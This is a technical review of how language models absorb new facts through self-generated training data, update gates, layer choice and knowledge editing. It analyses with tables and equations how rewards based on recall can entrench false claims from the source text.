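Tang and colleagues noticed that many of SEAL's outputs were nearly the same in content and format. They measured this partly by how far a compression program could shrink the text, since repetitive text shrinks more. SEAL's text compressed by a factor of 19.2, compared with 4.4 for text from the fixed prompts. This isn't surprising, because the outer loop scores each self-edit alone and trains the model to imitate the best one, so a self-edit gets no extra reward for differing from the others. With five texts per passage, this repetition hardly matters, and SEAL did lead at small scales.

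*Knowledge is Not Enough* questions a different assumption, that the model mainly needs better training text. Its method first trains a model on some passages with SFT, then uses reinforcement learning to make it better at answering questions about them from memory. It then adds the weight changes from reinforcement learning, called a "skill vector", to a model that has learned other passages. In the single-passage test, adding the vector to a model trained on self-edits written without SEAL's training raised accuracy from 39.7% to 56.9%, well above SEAL. Apparently, the facts were already in the weights, but the model was poor at retrieving them. With 200 passages, however, the skill vector and SEAL performed about equally well (58.7% and 58.2%).

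That result affects how a trainer should check whether a model has learned a doubtful fact. If a model can hold a fact but fail to produce it in a test, then a wrong answer to "Where is Benedict?" is weak evidence that the Portugal claim had no effect.

### Choosing training settings for puzzles

Zweiger and colleagues also tested a self-edit that contains no sentences, using puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each an input and its output. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new input. Earlier researchers had found that a model does better if it is first fine-tuned on transformed copies of the example pairs, such as rotated or reflected grids.

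Here the self-edit is a short form that the model fills in after reading the examples. The model decides whether to use each of four kinds of extra training data, and it picks the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and whether the loss covers all tokens or only the output tokens. The trainer then applies these settings, and the self-edit receives a reward if the updated model solves the puzzle.

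The model was Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 11 puzzles, with 15 self-edits for each, and discarded any settings that needed more than 375 training steps. They tested it on 8 other puzzles with 5 self-edits for each, or 40 attempts:

| Method | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no update | 0% |
| Settings chosen by the untrained model | 20% |
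| Settings chosen by SEAL | 72.5% |
| Best settings designed by people | 100% |

The success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%, or from 8 successes to 29. Zweiger and colleagues kept only puzzles that the small model could solve with good settings. The 100% in the last row therefore results from that selection, and the other figures are weak evidence of performance on ARC as a whole.

Choosing between training on all tokens and training on output tokens alone means choosing a loss mask, and chat training ordinarily uses only the output tokens. SEAL therefore offers a small precedent for a model that selects its own mask and learns from the results which selection works.

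This is very different from masking doubtful facts. The model picks one of two ready-made masks that select tokens by position, and it can't exclude a particular grid because that grid looks wrong. Its choice may not even depend on the puzzle. A single human-designed setting solved all eight, so a model could score well by finding one good form and filling it in the same way every time. Zweiger and colleagues make the same point when they explain that learning a fixed self-edit doesn't require a large training set. The success rates are also for whole forms, so they don't show how much the mask contributed.

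### Forgetting, cost and the supply of questions

SEAL's reward has no term for what an update damages. The CaMeLS outer loss includes a penalty for changing predictions on unrelated text, but a self-edit in SEAL can earn a full reward while it erases something the questions don't cover. Zweiger and colleagues tested the effect by updating a model on a sequence of eight passages and re-testing it on the earlier ones after each update. Accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually, without a sudden collapse. They suggest adding a penalty for such losses to the reward, or restricting the weight changes. (The next section covers later remedies.)

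Pari also told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than SFT (*Self-improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL*). In SEAL, though, reinforcement learning trains the model to write self-edits, and the facts themselves still enter the weights through SFT. The advantage would not automatically extend to that step.

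The method is also slow to train because it has to fine-tune and test a model for each reward, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. By comparison, a reward based on human preferences usually takes one pass through a reward model, and checking a mathematics answer may need only a text match. One round of 750 SEAL updates took about six hours on two high-end GPUs. Most of this computation happens in the outer training, but a deployed model would still need an update for every new passage, and Pari told VentureBeat that this would require new infrastructure.

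Finally, every training passage needs questions with reference answers. SQuAD includes these, but most text doesn't. Zweiger and colleagues propose that the model write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. This would remove the need for human labels and let SEAL train on almost any text. It would also tie the reward even more closely to the passage, because the model would take its reference answers from there. In Chauhan and colleagues' study of false beliefs, a model that supplied its own answer key almost never unlearned its error. An answer key taken from a false passage would likewise repeat the passage's errors.

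### The reward does not measure truth

In SQuAD, the reference answer to each question is a segment of the passage. GPT-4.1 grades the model's answers and is instructed "Do not use any outside knowledge". This makes sense for testing whether the model has absorbed the passage, since the grader's own beliefs would distort the result. But it also means the model is rewarded as much for learning a false passage well as for learning a true one.

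The reward depends only on the answer that the passage gives, $y_C$, and not on the true answer, $y^*$. The two presumably agree for most Wikipedia paragraphs, so rewarding recall also rewards truth there. When they differ, the reward favours self-edits that teach the error. For example, if a document wrongly places Benedict in Portugal, a self-edit that adds "Benedict is in southern Europe" and "Visitors to Benedict fly to Lisbon" gives the model more ways to connect the two names. It should therefore beat a self-edit that mentions the location once with a caution. If the model correctly answered "Hubbard County" after the update, the grader would mark it wrong.

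The arthritis claim gets through for a different reason. The model's answer that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis matches the reference answer before the update as well as after it. A self-edit about the passage therefore has to earn its reward on other questions, such as the one about the popping sound, and it can repeat the arthritis claim five times without lowering that reward. A self-edit that corrected the claim would risk a lower score, because the corrected model would no longer give the reference answer.

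This limit comes from the reward and the data, not the two-loop design. Zweiger and colleagues set out to help models absorb information more efficiently, and their results should be judged on that. But applying SEAL to text of mixed quality would train the model to write persuasive study sheets for the unreliable text too.

#### Errors that the self-edit adds

A self-edit can contain false statements even when the passage is true. The prompt asks for implications that follow "directly or indirectly", so the model may invent some. Suppose it adds "The gas enters the joint through the skin". If none of the five or so questions asks where the gas comes from, the false sentence has little or no effect on the reward. The outer loop then fine-tunes the model on the complete self-edit, which also trains it to add such sentences.

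The reward offers some protection. An invented sentence that contradicts a tested fact will tend to lower the score of the self-edit containing it, making that self-edit likely to lose to the other four. Errors are most likely to survive in details that no question covers, and more questions per passage would catch more of them.

SEAL's accuracy figures don't show how common such errors are, because they measure the updated model's answers and not the sentences it trained on. The closest measurements are those already given for DCT and EntiGraph. Only a minority of DCT's simple implications were strictly logical, while the source supported nearly all the factual sentences that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for EntiGraph. A 7-billion-parameter model asked for indirect implications could fall anywhere between these results, or outside them.

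A trainer could add DCT's double-check to SEAL, although in DCT it also rejected many valid statements. Tang and colleagues take a simpler precaution and instruct the generator to adhere strictly to the given text. Both measures are meant to keep the output faithful to the passage, and neither deals with errors in the passage.

#### What a reward for truth would need

VentureBeat reports that, with a suitable reward, SEAL could in principle learn to avoid training on harmful or malicious inputs. The same should hold for false inputs. Zweiger and colleagues did not test this, so the design below is speculative.

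As in the proposed change to CaMeLS, the trainer would test the updated model against independently verified answers. Let $V$ be a set of questions with verified answers $y^*$, and let $D$ be a set of questions about claims that nobody can verify. A possible reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(q,y^*)\in V}\big[a_{\theta'}(q,y^*) - a_{\theta}(q,y^*)\big] \;-\; \frac{\beta}{|D|}\sum_{q\in D} KL\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid q)\big) \;-\; \gamma\,u(SE)$$

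Here $a_\theta(q,y^*)$ is 1 if the model with weights $\theta$ answers $q$ correctly and 0 if not. The first term rewards an update for making answers more accurate. The second penalises it for shifting the model's answers about unverifiable claims, like the penalty suggested earlier for CaMeLS. In the third term, $u(SE)$ is the share of sentences in the self-edit that neither the passage nor any other evidence supports. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the penalties.

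Take the document that places Benedict in Portugal, and suppose three self-edits lead to the answers below. The outcomes are invented.

| Self-edit | Model's answer after the update | Passage's answer as the key | Verified answer as the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Benedict is in Portugal, so it is in Europe." | Portugal | Reward | No reward |
| "One document places Benedict in Portugal but gives no source." | Varies, as before | No reward | No reward |
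| "Benedict is in Hubbard County." | Hubbard County | No reward | Reward |

If nobody could verify where Benedict is, the question would move from $V$ to $D$, and the penalty would favour the cautious second self-edit because it doesn't change the model's answers.

A self-edit can attribute a claim, weaken it or state the correction, whereas a mask can only remove words from the loss. In principle, SEAL could therefore correct the belief that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, given a verified answer and a self-edit that says it doesn't. But a self-edit can also introduce errors that weren't in the data, which a mask can't do.

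Besides a new reward, training would need many false passages. If every passage were accurate, the verified answers would match the passages' answers, and the new reward would not teach the model caution. The trainer would also have to drop the rule of always keeping the best of five self-edits, so that the model could learn to respond to some passages with an empty self-edit.

As with CaMeLS, the model would also need evidence from outside the document, and in SEAL that evidence would have to be in the context $C$. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), which teaches models new facts through stories, similarly suggests that handling uncertainty may require models that "seek, assess, and verify new information before integrating it". SEAL does none of this at present, but its outer loop could reward a model for doing so if these steps were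 part of writing the self-edit.

The grader then has to be chosen more carefully. With SQuAD, it only has to compare two short answers. If the trainer had no verified answers and used a language model to judge truth from its own knowledge, SEAL would optimise for agreement with that model's judgements. A grader that accepted the popular view of knuckle-cracking would reward self-edits that repeat it, and the outer loop would train the model to write them more effectively.

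## Three extensions of SEAL: gating updates, choosing layers, designing templates

SEAL trains a model to write self-edits but leaves several other decisions to fixed rules. The trainer applies every update in full, adapts the same parts of the network each time, and supplies the instruction for writing the self-edit. Later researchers have replaced each rule with a test or a learned choice. Most wanted to reduce forgetting or improve recall, so it is unclear how their methods would treat a false statement that the model learns easily and without disrupting its other knowledge.

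### STABLE: testing an update before merging it

When a trainer merges a LoRA update into a model's weights after each passage in a stream, each merge can damage what the model learned from earlier passages. *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) adds a gate before the merge. The gate tests each update on questions about the earlier passages (anchor questions) and compares the resulting forgetting $f$ with a budget $\epsilon$. The trainer chooses one of three ways to measure $f$.

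The exact-match measure is the drop in accuracy on the anchor questions:

$$f_{\text{EM}} = \max(0,\ \text{EM}_{\text{before}} - \text{EM}_{\text{after}})$$

Despite the name, a language model decides whether each answer agrees with the reference answer.

The bits measure is the loss of confidence. The model answers the anchor questions before and after the update, and each time the trainer computes how improbable the model finds its own answer, averaged over the $T$ tokens:

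$$\text{bits}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad f_{\text{bits}} = \max(0,\ \text{bits}_{\text{after}} - \text{bits}_{\text{before}})$$

A budget of 0.08 bits lets the typical token probability fall to about 95% of its earlier value, since $2^{-0.08} \approx 0.95$.

The KL measure is the shift in the model's predictions, averaged over tokens that the updated model generates:

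$$f_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{before}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

This estimates the KL divergence from the first section, but with the two models swapped and the result in bits. It is large when the updated model gives answers that had low probability under the earlier model.

If an update turned a correct answer into a confident wrong one, exact match would fall and KL would probably rise. The bits measure would not change, because the model would be as sure of the new answer as it was of the old one.

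The gate then works as follows:

1. Measure $f$ with the full update in place. If $f \le \epsilon$, merge the update.
2. Otherwise, multiply the update by a factor $\alpha$ and search for the largest $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1 that meets the budget. The search tries five values, halving the range each time.
3. Merge the scaled update if the search succeeds, and reject the update if it fails.

Scaling weakens the whole update, so an $\alpha$ of 0.8 shrinks the changes from true and false sentences by the same factor.

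#### What the experiments show

Hoy and Celik tested the gates on Qwen2.5-7B with SQuAD passages. Each setting had 12 runs of eight updates. The first update in a run has no anchor questions, so the trainer merges it untested, which leaves 84 gated updates per setting. To score a setting, they compared the final model with the original one on the questions for each of the eight passages, and added up the eight differences:

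| Gate and budget | Merged whole | Scaled down | Rejected | Summed gain | Average gain per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 7% | 43 | 41 | 0 | +0.397 | +5.0 points |
| Exact match, 10% | 51 | 33 | 0 | +0.330 | +4.1 points |
| Bits, 0.08 | 34 | 50 | 0 | +0.216 | +2.7 points |
| Bits, 0.06 | 23 | 59 | 2 | +0.147 | +1.8 points |
| KL, 0.7 | 60 | 15 | 9 | +0.154 | +1.9 points |
| KL, 0.5 | 42 | 25 | 17 | −0.201 | −2.5 points |

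The main result is a gain of 0.397 under the exact-match gate, which the paper's conclusion describes as a cumulative improvement of 40%. However, accuracy on the average passage rose only from 33.5% to 38.5%. The gate never rejected an update, but it reduced the strength of about half of them.

Hoy and Celik's main results include only the better of two evaluations for each gate. They describe both evaluations as run under identical conditions, but their appendix lists a different KL budget for each. With the tighter budget, the model ended up worse than it started.

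More seriously, the appendix contains no run without a gate, and its "baseline" is the original model before any update. The experiment therefore only compares gates and can't show that gating prevents forgetting. The ranking of the gates is also uncertain. If the errors for the eight passages were independent, the summed final accuracy under the best gate would have a standard error of about 0.22, which is more than its lead over the bits gate.

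#### What the gate responds to

STABLE's gate responds to changes on the anchor questions. Suppose the stream includes the document that places Benedict in Portugal. The gate will merge that update in full as long as the model still answers the questions about earlier passages.

The document's question then becomes an anchor, with "Portugal" as the reference answer. If a later document gives the right answer, the exact-match gate will count the correction as forgetting. SQuAD has about five questions per passage, so if the Portugal document is the only earlier one, losing that answer lowers the score by up to 20 points, and the gate will scale down or reject the correction. With seven earlier passages, the same loss is about 3 points and fits within the budget. The gate therefore does nothing to keep the error out and, early in a stream, hinders its correction. Anchor questions with independently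 verified answers would avoid this, at least for the facts that have been checked.

### Gates that require an improvement

A stricter gate accepts an update only if it improves the model. Marín (2025), in *APE*, used this rule when fine-tuning a small model to summarise news. Each candidate update came from 200 articles, and Marín kept it only if performance rose by more than 2%. This experiment also lacks a run that accepts every update.

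Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) provide the missing control in *Selection Is Not Learning*. They studied three systems in which a model improves at mathematics by training on problems that it generates. Their gate freezes the updated model, compares it with the current one on fresh questions, and keeps whichever does better. They applied it to 64 updates from each system, then judged the accepted updates by the probability the model gave to correct answers on a separate set of questions. The gate accepted between 23% and 52% of the updates. Depending on the system, 47% to 77% of all updates were harmful, compared with 13% to 16% of the accepted ones. Accepting the same number of updates at random left the harmful share unchanged. The gate also kept 78% to 87% of the useful updates.

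Correct training data doesn't guarantee a useful update. In one system, 60 of 96 updates on problems with verified answers did not make correct answers more likely. Trainers therefore have good reason to test the finished update even after checking every fact in the data.

The test questions need to be fresh because a trainer often picks the best of several updates, and some of the winner's lead is luck. Suppose there are $K$ candidates, and each is tested on $m$ questions with noise of size $\sigma$. The chance that at least one worthless update appears to gain more than $\beta$ is at most

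$$K\exp\!\left(-\frac{m\beta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If the trainer tests the chosen update again on fresh questions, the factor $K$ disappears. Yang and colleagues prove this for positive margins $\beta$, but in their experiments they accepted any gain above zero, a rule the guarantee doesn't cover.

An example of such luck appears in newer work where the model changes its weights without gradient descent. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) contrasts this with SEAL, where the model writes training data that gradient descent then uses to update the weights. In the newer method, the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8 writes a program that constructs a weight change directly, for example by removing a direction of activity that is stronger when the model answers wrongly. Each round produces eight candidate changes, and the trainer merges the best one if it beats the current model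 on 500 hidden mathematics problems.

After five rounds, accuracy had risen by 2.50 points on those 500 problems and by 1.45 points on 500 others not used for selection. Some of the difference is probably due to accepting changes that scored well by chance. In the third round, for example, the accepted change gained 0.10 points, or two more correct answers out of 2,000.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model edit its own weights, then decide whether to submit or withdraw the edit after receiving the result of one test on held-out problems. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, partly because fewer answers hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion.

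These edits improve reasoning and don't add facts, but the gates come closer than STABLE's to testing truth, because a mathematics problem has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the training text. The same kind of gate could reject the Portugal claim if it used verified questions about places, including one about Benedict. One false fact would hardly change the score on 500 general questions, so an update that clearly improved the score could still include it.

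Rejecting a whole update also discards any good material in it. Yang and colleagues reduce this loss by storing correct solutions from every round, including rounds whose updated model they rejected. They later use the stored solutions to correct the current model on problems it gets wrong, while keeping its behaviour steady on those it gets right. With the same 64 solutions, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 0.54 points on average, while this method raised it by 1.39. For factual text, the equivalent would be to reject an update that contained the arthritis claim but keep the sentence about gas for another attempt, though someone would still have to determine which sentence to keep.

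### Choosing which layers to update

In SEAL's experiment on facts, the self-edits determine what text the model trains on. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) keeps that text fixed and trains the model to choose which layers to update. Its method, SCoL, gives the model a passage and a list of implications that a SEAL-trained model wrote beforehand. The model selects up to ten of its 28 layers. The trainer attaches LoRA adapters to those layers, trains them on the passage and its implications, and merges them into the model before moving to the next passage.

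#### A reward for learning minus forgetting

The reward adds the term for damage that SEAL lacks. For a candidate model $\theta'$ that has just learned passage $t$, it is

$$r_t = \text{Acc}_t(\theta') - \frac{\lambda}{t-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\big[b_s - \text{Acc}_s(\theta')\big]$$

$\text{Acc}_s(\theta')$ is the candidate's accuracy on the questions about passage $s$, and $b_s$ is the model's accuracy on them just after it learned that passage. The main experiments used $\lambda = 1$, so if a candidate answers 60% of the new questions correctly but average accuracy on the old ones falls from 40% to 30%, its reward is 0.5.

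For each passage, the model proposes ten lists of layers. The trainer tries all ten, merges the update with the highest reward, and continues with the changed model. After 50 passages, the trainer goes back to the model from the start of the round and trains it to prefer the better lists.

This outer step uses Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which learns from pairs. Let $a^w$ be the better list for passage $c$ and $a^l$ the worse one. For any list $a$, write

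$$\rho(a) = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid c) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid c)$$

for the change in its log-probability since the start of the round, when the model was $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss is the average over all pairs of

$$\left(\rho(a^w) - \rho(a^l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$ With $\beta = 0.5$, the loss is zero when the ratio of the better list's probability to the worse one's has grown by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. Beyond that point the loss pushes back, which is meant to stop the model from settling on one favourite list.

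Unlike SEAL's outer loop, a loss over pairs also teaches the model what to avoid. If a trainer had a reward for truth, this could help discourage self-edits that spread errors.

#### Results on SQuAD

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for two rounds and then tested it on a stream of 100 other passages. Immediate accuracy covers each passage just after its update, and retention covers the earlier passages at the end of the stream:

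| Method | Immediate accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no update | 28.17% | n/a |
| One update on all passages together | 26.52% | n/a |
| SEAL-style updates in sequence, all layers | 13.70% | 1.30% |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.78% | 20.10% |
| SCoL without the forgetting term | 34.30% | 14.64% |
| SCoL | 35.40% | 20.46% |

When sequential updates changed every layer, the model retained almost nothing, which is far worse than the gradual decline that Zweiger and colleagues saw over eight passages. The forgetting term in SCoL's reward raised retention by about 6 points without lowering immediate accuracy.

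Yet the original model answered 28.17% of the questions correctly without training on any of the passages. After updates on all 100, the SCoL model answered 20.46% of the questions about earlier passages correctly, a lower share than it would have with no updates.

The learned choice also did no better at retention than always updating the last ten layers. The difference was well within SCoL's standard error of 1.3 points. SCoL was clearly better in immediate accuracy, but that advantage may not come from fitting the layers to each passage. When Wang and colleagues continued training to a fourth round, one version of the model produced only five different layer lists for the 100 passages, down from more than 80. Its immediate accuracy stayed about the same, at 36.5%, so a few good lists seem to be enough.

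SCoL's comparison with training on all passages together may be unfair. The model ended that test below its starting point, whereas Zweiger and colleagues gained at least 11 points from 200 passages in one run. They used five self-edits per passage, while SCoL's comparison used one list of implications.

#### Results on LongBench v2

The second experiment used long documents from LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long texts. The model read each document in segments of 2,048 tokens, with an update after each one, and answered a question at the end without seeing the document. Since no questions came with the individual segments, the reward for learning was the rise in the segment's own log-probability:

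$$u = \log p_{\theta'}(c_t) - \log p_{\theta}(c_t)$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the update. The penalty was the average relative fall in the log-probability of earlier segments, rescaled to the same units. The model trained on documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens and then faced new documents of that length and longer ones of up to 64,000:

| Method | Shorter documents | Longer documents |
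|---|---|---|
| Question only | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| Full document in the prompt | 38.0% | 35.5% |
| Summary in the prompt | 39.3% | 36.0% |
| One update on the whole document | 39.5% | 41.5% |
| Updates in sequence, all layers | 36.5% | 23.0% |
| SCoL | 42.3% | 37.0% |

SCoL scored best on the shorter documents and second on the longer ones, where updating all layers did worse than not updating. The test had only 40 shorter and 20 longer documents. SCoL's 2.8-point lead on the shorter ones equals about one document, so its lead over ordinary sequential updates on the longer ones is more convincing.

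#### What the layer choice responds to

Wang and colleagues compared the layers the model picked with each layer's Fisher information, here the sum of squared gradients on the passage's implications, which indicates how strongly the training text would change that layer. SCoL's lists matched the layers with the highest Fisher information 45.1% of the time, compared with 35.7% expected for random lists. So the choice loosely follows the size of the gradient, and a large gradient comes from text to which the model assigns low probability, which could include both "Hubbard County" and "Portugal".

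The reward does not select for truth either. On SQuAD, the reference answers come from the passages. In the long-document version, the reward rises with the probability the model assigns to the text, so a segment that places Benedict in Portugal is rewarded more as the model assigns it a higher probability. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that continual updating may "internalize misinformation present in the input stream".

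The model can refuse a passage by naming no layers, which leaves its weights unchanged. In the current training, an empty list counts as a formatting failure and nearly always scores lower than lists that let the model learn the passage. With verified answers in the reward, an empty list could score highest for a false passage, but it would still reject the entire passage. Choosing layers can't separate the gas sentence from the arthritis sentence, because both pass through the same adapters. Even the stronger results from freezing feed-forward steps, described earlier, came from blocking new facts in general.

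### Letting the model design its own template

Zweiger and colleagues found that SEAL's results depend heavily on the human-written prompt for the self-edit. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* describes an attempt to have the model write that prompt too. Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before answering, proposes a template containing an instruction for turning any passage into training text and six training settings, such as the learning rate. It then follows the template to write a self-edit for each passage.

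In each round, the model wrote five templates and applied each one three times to each of 50 passages, for 750 test updates. The reward and the outer loop worked much as in SEAL. In one version, the model also received an archive of the two best and two worst templates so far. The researchers started the archive with templates from the SEAL paper, including its best one, the rewriting prompt.

The table gives accuracy on 200 other passages, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 3 points either way:

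| Template | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: implications | 20.3% | 26.3% | 23.9% | 27.9% | 27.4% |
| Human: rewrite | 50.3% | 46.9% | 45.6% | 43.6% | 40.7% |
| Model's own, no archive | 26.3% | 27.9% | 27.9% | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| Model's own, with archive | 4.4% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 37.7% | 36.5% |

The model's own templates peaked at 45.1%, while the rewriting prompt peaked at 50.3% before any training. The initial 4.4% came from a template with a learning rate so high that the update wrecked the model. The archive then recorded similar failures, and the next templates used safer settings.

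Human work contributed a good deal to the peak. The successful template asked for paraphrases in several formats followed by a list of implications, which is close to a combination of the two best human templates in the archive. No model-written template displaced those two.

It is less clear why the rewriting prompt got worse with training, since it improved in Zweiger and colleagues' experiments. The later study left the original passage out of the training text and used a different model. Its rewrites became shorter over the rounds, and the researchers suspect the model was learning to compress passages and lose facts. They also suggest that paraphrasing can subtly change facts. Including the original passage might guard against both problems, but it would also preserve any errors the passage contains.

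#### The collapse in variety

As training went on, the model's templates became nearly identical. The researchers scored how similar the five templates in each round were, with 1 meaning identical. Without the archive, the score for the instructions rose from 0.79 to about 0.92. With the archive, it rose from 0.81 to 0.98, and the training settings became exactly the same. The archive helped the model recover from its bad start, but it also made every later template resemble the same few examples.

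The outer loop is the most likely cause. It trains the model to imitate a few successful templates, so a template with a slight lead soon dominates the training data. SEAL's self-edits lost variety in a similar way. Active Reading, which Tang and colleagues compared with their seven fixed prompts, suggests that model-written strategies can stay varied. The model proposes study strategies for each document, but no outer loop trains it to repeat the successful ones. The resulting text was slightly more varied than the text from the fixed prompts. On SQuAD, Active Reading reached 90.3% accuracy with 120 million tokens, one point below the fixed prompts and 16 above SEAL. On long documents it fell further behind the fixed prompts, at 51.8% against 57.0%, partly because many of its strategies were poor.

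A template that suits one set of questions may not suit another. The subset of prompts that Tang and colleagues selected as best for SQuAD raised scores there by half a point but lowered them by 0.75 points on long documents.

#### What the template choice responds to

The search favours templates that help the model recall the passage's answers, and it doesn't check the sentences a template produces. Some templates were instructions to write material that isn't meant to be literally true, including hypothetical scenarios in one template and metaphors, contradictions or paradoxes in several written without the archive. The trainer fine-tuned the model on the resulting sentences as ordinary text, with no label to distinguish invented scenarios from facts.

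A template could also tell the model to name the source of each claim or to leave out claims that lack support. The model could propose such an instruction, but the reward did not favor keeping it. For the document about Benedict, a template that left out the unsupported location would earn a lower reward than one that repeated "Portugal" in five formats.

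## Knowledge editing: changing one fact in the weights

SEAL and its extensions give a model a text and test which facts the model learned from it. In knowledge editing, a trainer instead starts with a single fact and specifies a question and its new answer. An algorithm then computes a weight change that should alter only that answer.

### The task and its three tests

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, $(s, r, o)$. In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) define an edit as replacing the object, which gives $(s, r, o^*)$. If a model places Benedict in Louisiana, the trainer might replace (Benedict, located in, Louisiana) with (Benedict, located in, Hubbard County).

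Three tests are standard. Write $f$ for the model before the edit and $f^*$ for the model after it:

| Test | Example question | The edit passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Where is Benedict? | $f^*(q) = o^*$, here Hubbard County |
| Generality | In which county would you find Benedict? | $f^*(q) = o^*$ again, although the wording is new |
| Locality | What is the capital of Toledo District? | $f^*(q) = f(q)$, the same answer as before |

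None of these tests checks whether the new fact is true, so an edit that placed Benedict in Portugal could pass all three. The locality test compares the new answer with the old one, so it requires the model to keep any errors it already had.

### How an editor writes a fact into a layer

The best-known editors build on the account of feed-forward steps as key-value memories. They use "key" for the whole list of activations that the first half of the step produces, and "value" for the step's output. The second half is then a single matrix $W$ that turns one into the other, $v = Wk$. A "locate-and-edit" method works as follows:

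1. Find the layers that matter for the fact. One technique disturbs the model's activations, then restores them one at a time to see which ones bring the answer back.
2. Record the key $k$ that the subject, "Benedict", produces in such a layer.
3. Search for a value $v^*$ that makes the model answer "Hubbard County".
4. Change $W$ by an amount $\Delta W$ so that $(W + \Delta W)k = v^*$.

Many different changes would satisfy the last equation, so the editor picks the one that least disturbs other knowledge. It collects keys from a sample of ordinary text, usually Wikipedia, as the columns of a matrix $K_0$, and computes $C = K_0K_0^\top$. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, give the general solution. For a single fact it becomes

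$$\Delta W = \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top C^{-1}}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

Multiplying by the key $k'$ of some other subject shows the side effect:

$$\Delta W k' = (v^* - Wk)\,\frac{k^\top C^{-1}k'}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

The fraction is 1 for Benedict itself. If it is 0.1 for a neighbouring town, that town's value shifts by a tenth of the correction meant for Benedict. Kaplan and colleagues found the same interference between similar entities in fine-tuning, except that here $C^{-1}$ steers the change away from directions that the sample text uses heavily.

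The early editors are variations on this idea. ROME, from 2022, writes one fact into one layer. MEMIT, from 2023, writes many facts at once and spreads them over several layers. It also replaces the exact requirement with a compromise between storing the new values and preserving the old ones. AlphaEdit, which followed, uses a projection $P$ chosen so that $PK_0 = 0$. Applying $\Delta W P$ in place of $\Delta W$ gives

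$$(W + \Delta W P)K_0 = WK_0$$

so the layer's output for the sampled keys doesn't change at all. In practice, AlphaEdit has to treat directions that the sample uses only a little as if they were unused, or it would have no room left for edits.

Knowledge editing gives the trainer much more precise control than SFT does. The trainer chooses one fact, knows exactly which weights changed, and can undo the edit by subtracting the change. But the trainer has to supply the new answer.

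### Long sequences of edits

A single edit usually works, but keeping a model usable after hundreds or thousands of edits is difficult. When Jung and colleagues applied edits one after another, ROME and MEMIT ended with almost no reliability. On ZsRE, a set of factual questions, AlphaEdit scored 91% for reliability but only 57% for generality and 38% for locality. Jung and colleagues' own method stores the new facts outside the model and adds the relevant ones to the prompt, and it scored at least 94% on all three measures.

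Kwon and colleagues trace part of the damage to the sample text. Wikipedia contains little mathematics or code, so a $C$ computed from it leaves the directions the model uses for those skills largely unprotected. They had the model write its own sample, starting each passage from one random token. With this sample, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved 79.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after AlphaEdit had changed 20,000 facts, compared with 10.9% with the Wikipedia sample. The edits were made in batches, which probably damages a model less than making them one by one.

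Free text is harder to edit into a model than triples, because a paragraph has no single subject and object. *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits each passage at informative tokens and edits the model at those points. It uses a soft penalty to limit changes to general knowledge, and strict projection only to protect earlier edits. After 500 passages had been edited in one at a time, Qwen2.5-7B still classified the sentiment of sentences with 94.2% accuracy, compared with 93.8% before editing. Accuracy fell to nearly zero by 100 passages with two of the three rival methods, and by 500 with the third. The model's recall of the passages was less impressive. On one benchmark, its output after ManiEdit scored 39 out of 100 for word overlap with the target text, though with MEMIT it scored only 17.

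#### Damage that the standard tests miss

For doubtful facts, the most relevant side effect is one that none of the three tests measures. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to a model and then asked about facts that the edits had not touched. Each question came with a passage that agreed with the model's remembered answer or asserted a different one. Some of the conflicting passages presented a genuine update, and others a false claim. Anand measured how far the model leaned towards the alternative answer:

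$$M = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q, c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q, c)$$

where $c$ is the passage, $y_{\text{mem}}$ the remembered answer and $y_{\text{alt}}$ the alternative. A model that weighs evidence well should be right most often where it leans most strongly. Anand ranked the decisions by that strength and computed the average error rate as the model answered more and more of them, starting with the surest. The last column shows how much this average rose after editing Qwen2.5-7B:

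| Change to the model | MMLU accuracy | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 0 |
| Random change of matching size | 62.5% | 0.005 |
| 1,000 edits with cautious LoRA training | 62.8% | 0.107 |
| 1,000 edits with MEMIT | 60.5% | 0.102 |
| 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit | 27.5% | 0.164 |

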